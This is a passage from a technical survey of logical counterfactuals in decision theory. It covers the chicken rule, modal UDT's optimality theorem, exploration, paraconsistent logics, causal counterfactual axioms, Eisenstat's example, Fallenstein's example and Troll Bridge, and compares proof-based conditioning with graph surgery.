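Benson-Tilsen then asks which orders are safe for a designer who knows the actions and the possible payoffs, but not which action yields which payoff. The answer is that every list should start with the highest possible payoff, or with a symbol for infinity if payoffs have no upper limit. An agent that starts with infinity is in effect playing chicken. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, the agent records infinity for that action and then takes an action with an infinite record. Taking such an action is impossible if PA is sound.

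It follows that no other order guarantees the best action. Suppose that some list starts below a possible payoff y, and let A be the action whose list starts lowest. If another action has a true payoff of y, it dominates A, and the agent never takes A, however high A's payoff is.

This argument works only if the first action is worth more than y, so there is an exception when the list of possible payoffs is short. Suppose that only 0, 5 and 10 are possible, and that there are two actions, with ties going to the second. Starting at 10 for the first action and 5 for the second also gives the best payoff every time. The first action could be chosen over a better second action only if the first was worth 10 and the second more than 10, which is impossible.

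The result also assumes that PA is sound, that the agent has a halting oracle and finitely many actions, that the payoff depends only on which action the agent takes, and that PA can prove the true payoff of every action. The corollary compares search orders for one kind of agent, so it does not rule out other kinds of repair. Benson-Tilsen presents it as a small piece of evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to cripple their self-knowledge, and as a reason to study agents who do not know every consequence.

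### Modal UDT and its optimality theorem

Modal UDT expresses the search through outcomes, from best to worst, in provability logic, where formulas can contain □ ("it is provable that"). *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* presents this approach as a kind of causality for settings without ordinary causes, such as sentences about whole numbers.

The agent consists of one formula for each action, and the problem of one formula for each outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, let A₅ and A₁₀ mean that the agent takes the $5 or the $10, and let U₅ and U₁₀ mean that it gets 5 or 10. The problem is then U₅ ↔ A₅ and U₁₀ ↔ A₁₀. The agent tests these sentences in order and takes the action in the first one that holds:

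□(A₁₀ → U₁₀), □(A₅ → U₁₀), □(A₁₀ → U₅), □(A₅ → U₅).

Since U₁₀ is equivalent to A₁₀, the first sentence means that PA proves A₁₀ → A₁₀. This is true, so the agent takes the $10.

The formulas for the agent and the problem refer to each other, but the agent's formulas refer to outcomes only inside □. A theorem of provability logic guarantees that such definitions have a solution, and that any two solutions are provably equivalent. An algorithm can decide every question in this logic, so an ordinary computer can work out what the agent does, even though the agent is defined using unlimited proof searches.

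The optimality theorem concerns *provably extensional* problems, in which provability logic proves that two agents get the same outcome whenever they take the same action. Newcomb's problem qualifies if the predictor runs the agent's program, but not if the predictor fills the box only when it can *prove* that the agent will take one box. In that version, two agents can take the same action while only one of them provably does.

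*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* states the original theorem and a stronger one. According to the original, every provably extensional problem has a true sentence φ such that modal UDT does as well as any agent could if it searches for proofs in PA plus φ. The proof takes φ to be the complete table of what each action leads to. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove the right conditional for every action. It cannot stop earlier at an outcome better than any agent can get, because the axioms are all true and it would then have to get that outcome.

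The theorem is not trivial, even though φ gives the agent the answers. The agent that took the $5 could also prove the right payoffs and still chose wrongly, and the theorem shows that modal UDT does not make this mistake.

The stronger theorem compares modal UDT with any other decision theory that provability logic can express. Suppose the other theory takes action i and gets outcome j, and modal UDT's axioms are true and strong enough to prove both facts. Because the problem is extensional, modal UDT can prove that it would also get j by taking i. It then either takes i or has already stopped its search at an outcome at least as good.

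Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff found that the extra axioms can come from a single series instead of being tailored to the problem: "PA does not prove a contradiction", "PA does not prove that PA proves a contradiction", and so on. For any modal sentence without free variables, some axiom far enough along the series settles whether the sentence is true. According to a comment below the post, Fallenstein checked the result for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken.

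The theorem does not show how an agent should find a strong enough axiom. The axiom depends on the problem, and no version with fixed axioms does best on every extensional problem. The theorem also does not cover problems that are not extensional, including those in which others reason about what the agent provably does. Its standard of success is what another program would get in the agent's place, which is not quite the same as what this program would get if it acted differently. Modal UDT also requires a world that contains one decision-maker and can be described by a few modal formulas. A world that develops step by step, like a cellular automaton, does not naturally take that form.

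### Forced exploration

An agent that learns from experience can avoid the spurious conditional by sometimes trying the other action. Under epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least a small probability ε. In a long series of five-and-ten problems, an agent stuck on the $5 will occasionally take the $10, see that it pays $10, and change its estimate. After that, it loses an average of 5ε dollars per round because it still takes the $5 with probability ε.

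Demski and Garrabrant stress that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it knew it was not exploring in a given round, it could treat what it had learned from exploring as irrelevant to that round. They suggest that an agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is a probabilistic relative of the chicken rule, but here the agent actually does take the different action.

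Even so, an agent can misjudge an action by relying on what happened when it explored. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an epsilon-explorer applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores. The interviewer can read the applicant's source code, or is an excellent judge of character, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. Stealing as an exploration action may pay well, because the interviewer may not predict it or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly. But stealing as a normal action is a bad idea, because the interviewer can see that the applicant is untrustworthy. Exploration therefore gives the agent accurate information about unpredictable thefts, when it needs to know the result of a policy of theft.

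The same difficulty arises in Newcomb's problem, where it can be calculated. A reader of Slepnev's 2011 post proposed assuming in the proof that each run of A() has a small probability p of being replaced by a program that chooses at random. Suppose that A() normally takes both boxes and that the runs for the prediction and the choice are replaced independently. The predictor then fills the opaque box with probability p/2, whatever the agent does. With p = 0.01, taking one box is worth 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 and taking both is worth $6,000. If the two runs were always replaced together, taking one box would be worth $1,000,000 and taking both would be worth $1,000. Slepnev considered the second assumption too strong.

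Independent exploration measures what graph surgery computes when it cuts the graph at the physical action. Exploration repairs the five-and-ten problem, where nothing else depends on the agent's program, but it loses the link between copies of the agent that the proof-based method was meant to find. It also needs a series of similar problems, so an agent that faces a choice only once has nothing to learn from.

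### Logics that block explosion

Another approach is to change the logic so that a false statement no longer implies everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* defines a logic as paraconsistent if contradictory premises do not entail every conclusion. Classical logic derives an arbitrary statement B from a contradiction in two steps. From A, it infers "A or B". From "A or B" and "not A", it infers B. Many paraconsistent logics reject the second step, called the disjunctive syllogism.

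Relevance logics, one family of these, also require a connection between a conditional's antecedent and its consequent. In such a logic, A() ≠ 10 does not by itself imply A() = 10 → U() = 0, which removes the step that made the spurious conditional true. An agent using such a logic could know that it will take the $5 and still reason sensibly about taking the $10, without playing chicken.

This repair weakens the agent's logic. Someone who knows that the money is in the left box or the right box, and that it is not in the left one, normally infers that it is in the right one. An agent that gives up this kind of inference, called disjunctive syllogism, in general loses a basic tool. Adaptive logics are meant to limit this loss by applying classical rules wherever no contradiction appears and a weaker logic where one does.

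Relevance is also hard to define exactly. A common requirement is that the two halves of a conditional share a basic sentence, but the disjunctive syllogism, written as a conditional, meets this requirement. In a comment on Armstrong (2012), *Paraconsistency and relevance*, a reader objected that paraconsistent logics avoid the most obvious difficulties, but that nobody has a good explanation of why any particular one should be right. Even a logic that matched every intuition about logical counterfactuals would only have been fitted to those intuitions, and we would still need an account of what such claims mean and why an agent should act on them.

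One can also keep classical logic and drop some of the premises. In the comments on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, a reader proposed that the agent assume A() = a and then add its other beliefs one at a time in a fixed order, discarding any that contradict what it has already accepted. People seem to do something like this when they imagine Al Gore winning the 2000 US election. They give up the belief that George W. Bush won Florida and keep the belief that 271 is more than 266.

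For the five-and-ten problem, the order would be A() = 10, then the code of U() apart from A(), and last the code of A(). The agent would derive the payoff of 10 before it reached the code that contradicts its assumption, and would then discard that code. Slepnev welcomed the idea but replied that the hard part is separating U() from A(), since nobody knew how to factor one program out of another. Ordering the remaining beliefs is also difficult. The reader suggested putting general laws before particular facts, but could not say how far human habits were a good guide.

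## Where the two methods agree and where they part

Repairs such as the chicken rule keep PA from ruling out any of the agent's actions. When these repairs succeed, the proof-based method often assigns the same payoffs as graph surgery, and a short proof shows when the payoffs must be the same.

### A condition for agreement

Take a graph with a single node for A()'s output and a rule f that computes the payoff from that node. Setting the node to a gives the payoff f(a). Now suppose that two conditions hold:

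1. PA proves U() = f(A()).
2. PA does not prove A() ≠ a.

Then f(a) is the only payoff that PA can prove from A() = a.

The first condition gives A() = a → U() = f(a). U() returns only one number, so if PA also proved A() = a → U() = u for some other number u, it would prove A() ≠ a, which the second condition rules out.

This proof does not depend on how A() works. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor and in the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, PA can derive f from the code of U(), which calls A() twice. A modeller builds the same f into a graph by drawing one node for both calls.

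Either condition can fail while the other holds. The one-line program that always returns Low meets the first condition but not the second, since PA proves that it does not return High. The first condition fails in the earlier example with Left and Right, where the payoff depends on a sentence G that PA can neither prove nor refute. Surgery gives 10 for Left if G is true and 0 if G is false, so whoever fills in the graph has to know whether G is true.

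The first condition can also fail in a less obvious way. When PA cannot prove the graph's rule f, it may still prove U() = h(A()) for a different function h. The proof-based method then gives a definite payoff for each action, with no sign of an error, but the payoffs differ from those given by surgery.

This can happen because the two methods discard different things. Proving A() = a → U() = u in PA amounts to proving U() = u in PA with A() = a as an extra axiom. That enlarged theory still contains everything that follows from A()'s code, including whatever the code implies about why A() would return a. If A() does not return a, proof-based conditioning has to discard some other truth, which can only be one that PA cannot prove. Surgery discards the rule that computes A()'s output and keeps every truth that is not downstream of that output, whether or not PA can prove it.

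### The Galles and Pearl axioms

One can also compare the methods by the laws they obey. Galles and Pearl proposed three laws for counterfactuals about systems of equations, which Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, sets out alongside several others. Let x, w and y be statements that give values to the variables X, W and Y, and let x ⇒ y mean "if someone set X to the value in x, Y would have the value in y". The laws are:

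- Effectiveness: x ⇒ x. A variable has the value that someone sets it to.
- Composition: if x ⇒ w and x ⇒ y, then (x and w) ⇒ y. Setting W to a value that it would have had anyway changes nothing.
- Reversibility: if (x and w) ⇒ y and (x and y) ⇒ w, then x ⇒ y. If W and Y each bring about the other, both already have those values.

Galles and Pearl's *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998) argues that effectiveness and composition are enough to characterize graphs without loops. Halpern later found problems in the completeness proof and added further axioms. Reversibility follows from composition when there are no loops, so it matters mainly for systems with feedback.

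To test provable conditionals, we can read x ⇒ y as "PA proves x → y". Effectiveness holds because x → x is always true. Composition also holds, but the inference behind it is too permissive, because classical logic goes from x → y to (x and w) → y for any w, not just for a w that x would bring about. Suppose a program contains the lines dry := 1 and lit := struck × dry. PA proves that if struck = 1 then lit = 1, so it also proves that if struck = 1 and dry = 0, then lit = 1. Surgery sets struck to 1 and dry to 0, and gets lit = 0.

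Reversibility can fail under proof-based conditioning. Let Y and W each equal 1 if the undecidable sentence G is true and 0 if it is false, and let X always equal 1. PA proves that if X = 1 and W = 1, then Y = 1, because W = 1 only when G is true. It likewise proves that if X = 1 and Y = 1, then W = 1. Reversibility would then require PA to prove X = 1 → Y = 1, but PA cannot, because X always equals 1 and the proof would also prove G. In general, when both premises hold, the conclusion holds exactly when PA proves that x implies at least one of w and y.

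Surgery obeys reversibility here if the graph has arrows from G to Y and from G to W. Setting W to 1 doesn't affect Y, so Y equals 1 under that setting only if G is true, and in that case Y equals 1 without the setting too.

A pair of equations from Halpern's paper, X = Y and Y = X, shows where the difference comes from. Each variable is 0 or 1. Setting either to 1 makes the other 1, but if nobody intervenes, both may be 0. Halpern counts a counterfactual as true if its consequent holds in *every* solution of the equations, much as PA proves a conditional only if it holds in every model of PA. Reversibility is valid when each setting leaves exactly one solution, but PA has many models, and G is true in some and false in others.

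Two simpler axioms on Halpern's list matter more to an agent. The first is that a variable has at most one value under a given setting, and the second is that it has at least one. Provable conditionals violate the first when PA proves A() ≠ a, and the second when the payoff depends on G. By contrast, the spurious conditionals in the five-and-ten problem satisfy effectiveness and composition, so an agent can respect those two laws and still take the $5.

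Interventions on programs can violate composition. In Icard's story about Alf's neighbours, both Bea and Cam go if Alf is in trouble. By composition, Cam would go if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, but in Icard's program Cam stays at home. Icard explains that an intervention can disrupt the sequence of steps a program runs through, whereas a system of equations describes a solution. Composition holds again if the model has separate variables for whether Bea is already on her way when Cam looks and whether she goes in the end.

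Programs can break reversibility too. Suppose that every variable starts at 0 and the program is:

```
if W = 1 then Y := 1
if Y = 1 then W := 1
```

Holding W at 1 makes Y equal 1, and holding Y at 1 makes W equal 1, but without an intervention both stay at 0. The full comparison is:

| Law | Surgery on a graph without loops | Intervention on a program | Provable conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
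| Effectiveness | Holds | Holds if the program halts | Holds |
| Composition | Holds | Can fail | Holds |
| Reversibility | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| At most one value | Holds | Holds | Fails if PA proves A() ≠ a |
| At least one value | Holds | Fails if the program never halts | Can fail if the payoff depends on an undecidable sentence |

We can't choose between surgery and proof-based conditioning using these laws alone, since the two forms of surgery already differ on composition. Decision problems are a sharper test because a wrong counterfactual leads the agent to a worse outcome.

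### Eisenstat's example

In three known problems, the payoff depends on a fact about provability and the two methods recommend different actions. The first is by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, the second is by Fallenstein, and the third is called Troll Bridge. Each offers a safe action, whose payoff nobody disputes, and a risky one:

| Problem | Safe action | Risky action, by provable conditionals | Risky action, by surgery |
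|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat's example | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Fallenstein's example | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Troll Bridge | 0 | −10 | 10 |

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses these two programs:

```
U():
    if A() = 1 then
        if PA is consistent then return 10
        else return 0
    else return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10" then return 1
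    else return 2
```

This agent is a simplified modal UDT. It can stop after one test because action 2 has a payoff of 5, so action 1 is better only if its payoff is 10.

PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 0. Eisenstat shows this by considering the theory that consists of PA plus the statement "A() = 1 and U() ≠ 0". This theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. A slightly shorter argument, which also works inside PA, is:

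1. Suppose A() = 1. By the code of A(), PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
2. PA can check that A()'s search succeeds, so PA also proves A() = 1.
3. PA therefore proves U() = 10.
4. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
5. By Gödel's second theorem, PA is inconsistent.
6. U() therefore returns 0.

PA is consistent, so A() returns 2 and gets 5. In the graph, PA's consistency is a node with an arrow to U(), and it is not downstream of A()'s output. Setting the output to 1 therefore leaves PA consistent and gives a payoff of 10.

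The conditional about action 1 is not spurious in the way the five-and-ten conditionals were, because PA does not prove A() ≠ 1. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including the one A() searches for, and A() would return 1. So if PA proved A() ≠ 1, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The second condition for agreement therefore holds, and 0 is the only payoff PA can prove for action 1. The first condition fails. PA cannot prove that action 1 pays 10, because that depends on PA's consistency, but it proves a rule on which action 1 pays 0.

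Eisenstat traces the problem to the inference from A() = 1 to the success of the proof search (step 1 above). The inference is logically valid but "causally backwards", since the search causes the action. Surgery blocks such inferences by cutting the links between a node and its causes, but at the time Eisenstat saw no good logical counterpart to this cut. The same proof also implies that PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure whether action 1 would yield 10 or 0, but finds it surprising that a theory of counterfactuals should give the less intuitive answer with certainty.

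Limiting the length of the proofs A() searches does not solve the problem. If the limit is n, PA can prove by computation that A() returns 2, so it proves A() ≠ 1 and hence A() = 1 → U() = 10. But every proof of this conditional is longer than n, or A() would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 yields 0 is much shorter, because its length grows only with the logarithm of n. This counted against Garrabrant's conjecture, which would have used proof length to identify the genuine counterfactuals.

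### Fallenstein's odd counterfactuals

Fallenstein's example, which *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* also counts against the conjecture, exposes a side effect of the chicken rule. Action 2 pays 5. Action 1 pays 10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take it, in which case it pays 0. In the notation of modal UDT:

U₁₀ ↔ A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁

U₅ ↔ A₂

U₀ ↔ A₁ ∧ □¬A₁

No agent gets 0. If PA proves that an agent does not take action 1, the agent does not take it, because PA proves only truths. So every agent that takes action 1 gets 10, including a program that always returns 1.

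Modal UDT takes action 2. To see why, let Q be the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁, "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it does not". By the definition of U₀, Q implies A₁ → U₀. PA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose that PA proves Q. PA then also proves A₁ → U₀.
2. Suppose that the agent takes action 1. Modal UDT tests payoffs from best to worst, and PA proves A₂ → U₅, so the search gets no further than that test. The agent must have found a proof of A₁ → U₁₀ or of A₁ → U₅.
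3. Either of these contradicts A₁ → U₀ unless the agent does not take action 1. So PA proves ¬A₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together establish Q.

So PA proves □Q → Q, and by Löb's theorem it proves Q. PA therefore proves A₁ → U₀. The agent compares 0 with 5 and takes action 2.

Surgery gives 10 for action 1. PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1, because if it did, it would also prove A₁ → U₁₀, and the agent would take action 1. The exception therefore does not apply, even when surgery changes the agent's output.

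The error is easier to see in the models of PA, which serve as the worlds the agent considers. Modal UDT's search order, like the chicken rule, guarantees a model in which the agent takes action 1. But in every such model, the agent takes action 1 only because "PA proves that the agent does not take action 1" is true there. The agent therefore judges action 1 only by worlds in which it takes the action for this peculiar reason.

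Fallenstein was concerned that nothing flags the mistake. When the payoffs depend on a sentence such as G, PA proves no outcome for either action, so we know not to expect a good choice. In Fallenstein's example, PA proves exactly one outcome for each action and rules out neither action. By Fallenstein's own definition of what an action leads to, the agent therefore chose correctly, since 5 is more than 0. The argument does not work against a modal UDT that uses a stronger theory than PA, but one could construct a similar problem for that theory.

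### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents Eisenstat's example through a story that Demski thinks Benson-Tilsen invented. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

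Demski's agent is more general than Eisenstat's. It looks for provable payoffs for both actions and takes the action with the highest one, so it avoids the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that it tests payoffs from best to worst, starting with crossing, and let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that PA proves B.
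2. Suppose that the agent crosses. PA proves that staying off the bridge pays 0, so the agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or that it pays 0.
3. Either conditional conflicts with B, so PA proves that the agent does not cross.
4. PA therefore proves every conditional about crossing, including "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10". The agent tests this sentence first and crosses if it has a proof. PA can verify all this, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
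5. PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 establish B.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves B, so the agent stays off the bridge.

A reader noticed that Demski's original version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses. This is not valid in general, because it would let us infer S → B from S → (□B → B) for any sentence S. Taking S to be □B → B would then give (□B → B) → B for every B, which PA cannot prove in general. The version above avoids the problem by discharging the crossing assumption before it applies Löb's theorem.

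Graph surgery gives crossing a payoff of 10, because the consistency of PA does not depend on what the agent does. An agent unsure whether PA is consistent can use the same graph. If it gives consistency a probability of q, crossing has an expected payoff of 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10, so the agent should cross if q is above 0.5.

Demski objects to the proof-based agent's reason for staying off the bridge. The agent ought to be uncertain about what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would blow up, and it reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski does not fault the decision to stay off, because the agent acts only on proofs and cannot prove that the bridge is safe without proving that PA is consistent.

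Armstrong objected in the comments that the proof no longer works if the agent crosses by default when its search finds nothing. Demski replied that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on its default action. Demski expected the same certainty of disaster if the troll also blew up the bridge whenever the agent crossed by default, but had not checked this proof in detail. The agent would no longer seem to control whether PA is consistent, but it would still reject crossing because of a circular argument.

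### An agent that can weigh the risk

Demski considers a probabilistic version of the problem more damaging. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. It follows these rules in order:

1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If not crossing has probability 0, do not cross.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected payoff, and do not cross if they are equal.

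The first two rules are a form of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule. Suppose PA proves B, the sentence that crossing yields −10. The agent is then certain of B, so crossing cannot have the higher expected payoff. If the agent crosses anyway, it does so because of the first rule, and the bridge blows up. Hence PA proves □B → B, and Löb's theorem again gives B.

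The agent never crosses, however small the penalty for being blown up. Suppose the penalty were only 0.000001. An agent that weighed the risk should cross if it thought the bridge had more than about a one in ten million chance of holding. This agent doesn't cross because it gives the bridge no chance of holding if it does.

One reader replied that a sensible agent would be 99% sure of its own consistency and would cross. Demski answered that, if the argument works, even an uncertain agent becomes certain of the conclusion when it finds the proof. Another reader pointed out that an agent with limited reasoning may cross before it has found the proof. One could define □ as "the agent can find a proof", but the standard form of Löb's theorem does not cover a search that can prove only finitely many things. Demski accepted that this complicates the argument and requires extra assumptions, but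 expected a version of Löb's theorem for bounded proofs to fill the gap.

Learning from experience may not prevent this failure either. Demski describes an agent that uses a logical inductor, occasionally explores at random, and faces the bridge repeatedly. In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses as an exploration step. The agent may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops crossing. Demski states this result without proving it.

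An agent that learns only from rewards does not have this problem. If the troll punishes exploration, such an agent may never learn to cross, but one that starts out optimistic will cross every time and collect 10. Whether such an agent crosses depends on its initial beliefs, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross whatever it initially believes.

Troll Bridge leaves proof-based agents in what Demski calls a catch-22. Spurious proofs can make an agent take the $5 if it lacks the chicken rule, but adding the rule means there is always a possible "dumb reason" for acting, which the troll can exploit.

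### Is the agent reasoning badly?

Several readers defended the agent. One restated its argument in a way that makes it sound reasonable. In this version, the agent can cross only if it has proved that crossing is a good idea, which means it has also proved its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can prove its own consistency, so the bridge would blow up.

Demski conceded that this reasoning is not obviously pathological, but compared it with a mistake in chess. A player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. The player then reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. Demski later accepted that a move that looks foolish can be good evidence of foolish moves to come. This inference makes no sense, however, if the move looks foolish only *because* of the foolish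 moves expected to follow it. Demski was willing to consider that the purely logical agent might be reasoning sensibly, since it has an independent reason not to cross, namely that it cannot prove crossing is safe. The probabilistic agent lacks such a reason because it could have taken a calculated risk.

Another reader defended the conditional but not the agent's use of it. Someone who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent itself, while deciding, should consider only the effects of crossing. Demski agreed, and likens Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion because of this distinction between evidence and effects. In both problems, an agent that treats its action as evidence of a hidden defect avoids the action. On this view, proof-based conditioning is a kind of evidential decision theory.

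A bolder defence accepts that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. One reader imagined the agent arguing that everything else controls this too, since a ball that both stopped and kept rolling would also make PA inconsistent. Demski replied that an agent can doubt PA without thinking that the world might contradict itself, since PA proves that no statement is both true and false. Demski also objected that it seems absurd for the bridge to be certain to collapse mainly because the agent thinks so, and that agents who reason this way get worse results. Demski did not find the idea of controlling consistency absurd in itself.

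### Eisenstat's case for causal-style counterfactuals

Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for causal decision theory. The term is used broadly here for any theory that evaluates actions by counterfactuals instead of by conditioning, whether the counterfactuals rest on physical causes, logical causes or something else. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski recounts being unconvinced at first, because nobody could say what logical causation was or which logical counterfactuals were correct.

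Eisenstat did not think the theory had to answer those questions. Probability theory requires only that beliefs be consistent with each other. For example, the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. It does not specify which beliefs are correct. Counterfactuals could likewise be beliefs subject to a few constraints. One constraint is that if B is true, and A would be true if B were, then A is true. An agent can therefore test what it expects from an action by taking it.

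This blocks the Troll Bridge proof at the step from "PA proves that crossing is bad" to "the agent crosses only if the chicken rule makes it cross". The agent acts on what it believes *would* happen if it crossed, and it can still expect a utility of 10 from crossing even if PA proves the material conditional "if the agent crosses, the outcome is bad".

Demski objected that any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations is vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. The argument favors evidential decision theory, which fails at Troll Bridge. Eisenstat eventually accepted Demski's argument.

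Demski also worries that permissive counterfactuals can prevent an agent from learning. In a repeated Newcomb's problem, the small box contains $1, and the large box contains $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box. An agent with ordinary causal beliefs takes only the large box once, as an experiment, and gets $10. It concludes that it would have received $11 by taking both. It never observes what the other action would have paid on that round, so nothing corrects the belief. Demski suspects that such an agent could keep its causal beliefs forever, but lists this as an open question.

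Demski came to favor a combination of the two views, which he thought Eisenstat mostly shared. On this view, counterfactual and conditional expectations should be equal in situations that actually occur, but the agent should not compute one from the other, so they can differ in hypothetical situations. Suppose the agent at the bridge has counterfactual and conditional expectations of 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The Löbian argument assumes that PA proves B. Under that assumption, the conditional expectation for crossing drops to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent then crosses because crossing looks good, which is not a dumb reason, so the bridge holds. B therefore does not follow from its own provability, and Löb's theorem gives no proof of B. The agent's actual conditional expectation can then also stay at 10, which leaves no gap for a bookmaker to exploit.

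This agent resembles one that uses surgery, because a proof about its action does not determine how it values that action. Unlike surgery, the proposal does not include a method for finding the right values. Demski had not constructed such a theory, and did not settle what would make the two kinds of expectation agree when it matters.

### Is the problem fair?

Some supporters of proof-based decision theory told Demski that Troll Bridge is unfair. They argued that if the agent is right to think it controls the consistency of PA, its reasoning is not dumb and the troll is punishing it for no reason. Demski agreed that whether Troll Bridge counts against the theory depends almost entirely on whether that belief is reasonable.

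Some trolls are clearly unfair. Demski suggests that a real Troll Bridge should defeat the agent whatever its initial beliefs, but that it should still seem as if the agent could simply cross safely. A troll that punished anyone who crossed without a record of safe crossings would fail the second test, because no agent could ever build up such a record and every agent would be right to stay away. A troll that blew up the bridge whenever the agent's counterfactuals differed from its conditional expectations would also fail it. Evidential agents do not cross, and this troll would punish all other agents, so no other way of reasoning would do better.

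Fallenstein's work on modal UDT includes a problem of this hopeless kind. It punishes every agent that acts as one fixed agent does and rewards every agent that acts differently. The fixed agent always loses, although another simple program would win in its place. If the fixed agent acted differently, it would still match itself and be punished. It had no better option, so its loss is no evidence of bad reasoning.

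The purely logical Troll Bridge and Eisenstat's example avoid this unfairness, because the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, which is the same for every agent. Both problems are therefore extensional, and the optimality theorem for modal UDT applies to them. With "PA is consistent" as an extra axiom, the agent can prove that the risky action yields 10, so it takes it. A troll that blows up the bridge if the *enlarged* theory is inconsistent would require a further axiom.

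Because PA is consistent, the troll in the logical version never blows up anyone. Any program that crosses the bridge gets 10, whatever its reasons, but the proof-based agent does not cross.

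## Does surgery assume the graph it needs?

Graph surgery assigns crossing the troll's bridge a value of 10 because whoever drew the graph included no arrow from the agent's output to the consistency of PA. One defender of the proof-based agent thought that the agent does control whether PA is consistent. Someone who agreed would add the arrow, and surgery on that graph would assign crossing a value of −10. Both calculations are correct, so surgery cannot determine which graph to use.

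The five-and-ten problem raises the same difficulty. When the proof-based agent takes the $5, PA proves that the payoff follows each of these rules:

- g: returning 5 pays 5, and returning 10 pays 10.
- h: returning 5 pays 5, and returning 10 pays 0.

The rules g and h differ only for an output that A() never returns. The graph contains g, so setting the output to 10 gives a payoff of 10. If it contained h, surgery would give 0 and favor the $5, without any contradiction. Surgery does not discover that "if A() returned 10, U() would return 10", because the modeller put that into the graph at the start. The objection is therefore that surgery avoids spurious counterfactuals only because the modeller has already decided what depends on the agent's output, and how.

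Surgery does more in a larger graph, where it combines many small dependencies to work out distant effects. But each arrow and its rule make up a claim about what one value would be if another were different. When the values are outputs of fixed computations, those claims are themselves logical counterfactuals.

### Finding the agent and its copies

Soares and Fallenstein say that defining UDT by surgery requires a graph of both causal and logical connections, a node in it for the agent's algorithm, and a way to carry a change at that node through the rest of the graph. Given these, the definition takes only a few lines, but Soares and Fallenstein had no general method for obtaining them.

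Ordinary causal graphs already raise part of the difficulty. An accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons but no part labelled "action", so the modeller has to draw a boundary around some of the parts and treat what they do together as the action. This is often possible but becomes hard when, for example, an agent spreads itself across several machines. A logical graph also requires the modeller to separate algorithms from the physical processes that run them, so that two distant processes can share a node.

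To do that, the modeller has to recognise copies. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the opponent's program may be obfuscated or written in another programming language. Comparing the text of the two programs would then miss the copy.

Matching outputs are also a poor test of whether two programs should share a node. Suppose that A() cooperates after long deliberation, and that its opponent is a one-line program that always cooperates. The opponent would cooperate whatever A() did, so with the payoffs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, A() would get 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. A modeller who gave both programs one node because their outputs match would calculate 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and so would recommend cooperating, which is the worse action. The modeller needs a test stricter than matching outputs but looser than matching text.

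The proof-based method handles this opponent without help. From the single line, PA proves that the opponent cooperates and therefore that defecting leads to 3.

Even after finding the copies, the modeller has to decide which other nodes a change at the agent's node affects. A program that runs A() and repeats its answer is clearly affected. Soares and Fallenstein ask about programs that correlate with A() without referring to it, and agents that act on an imperfect model of A(). Suppose a predictor uses a simplified version of A() that usually gives the same answer. The two programs' actual outputs do not determine whether the simplified version would have returned something else if A() had.

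Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge the gap in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. They argue that a full specification of FDT will need a theory of logical counterfactuals and of similarity between algorithms, but that the classic decision problems do not require one. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent fully controls its exact copies and that its control drops off sharply as the logical correlation weakens, then ask how this would work.

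### An opponent who usually copies the agent

The modeller has to supply much of the structure when the opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The graph has a node for the agent's algorithm, with arrows to both players' actions, and a random variable that decides whether the opponent copies or reverses the agent's choice. There is no arrow between that variable and the algorithm. With the payoffs of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, setting the algorithm node gives an expected payoff of 1.6 for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting. Soares and Fallenstein note that producing such a graph is harder than detecting every perfect copy of the agent.

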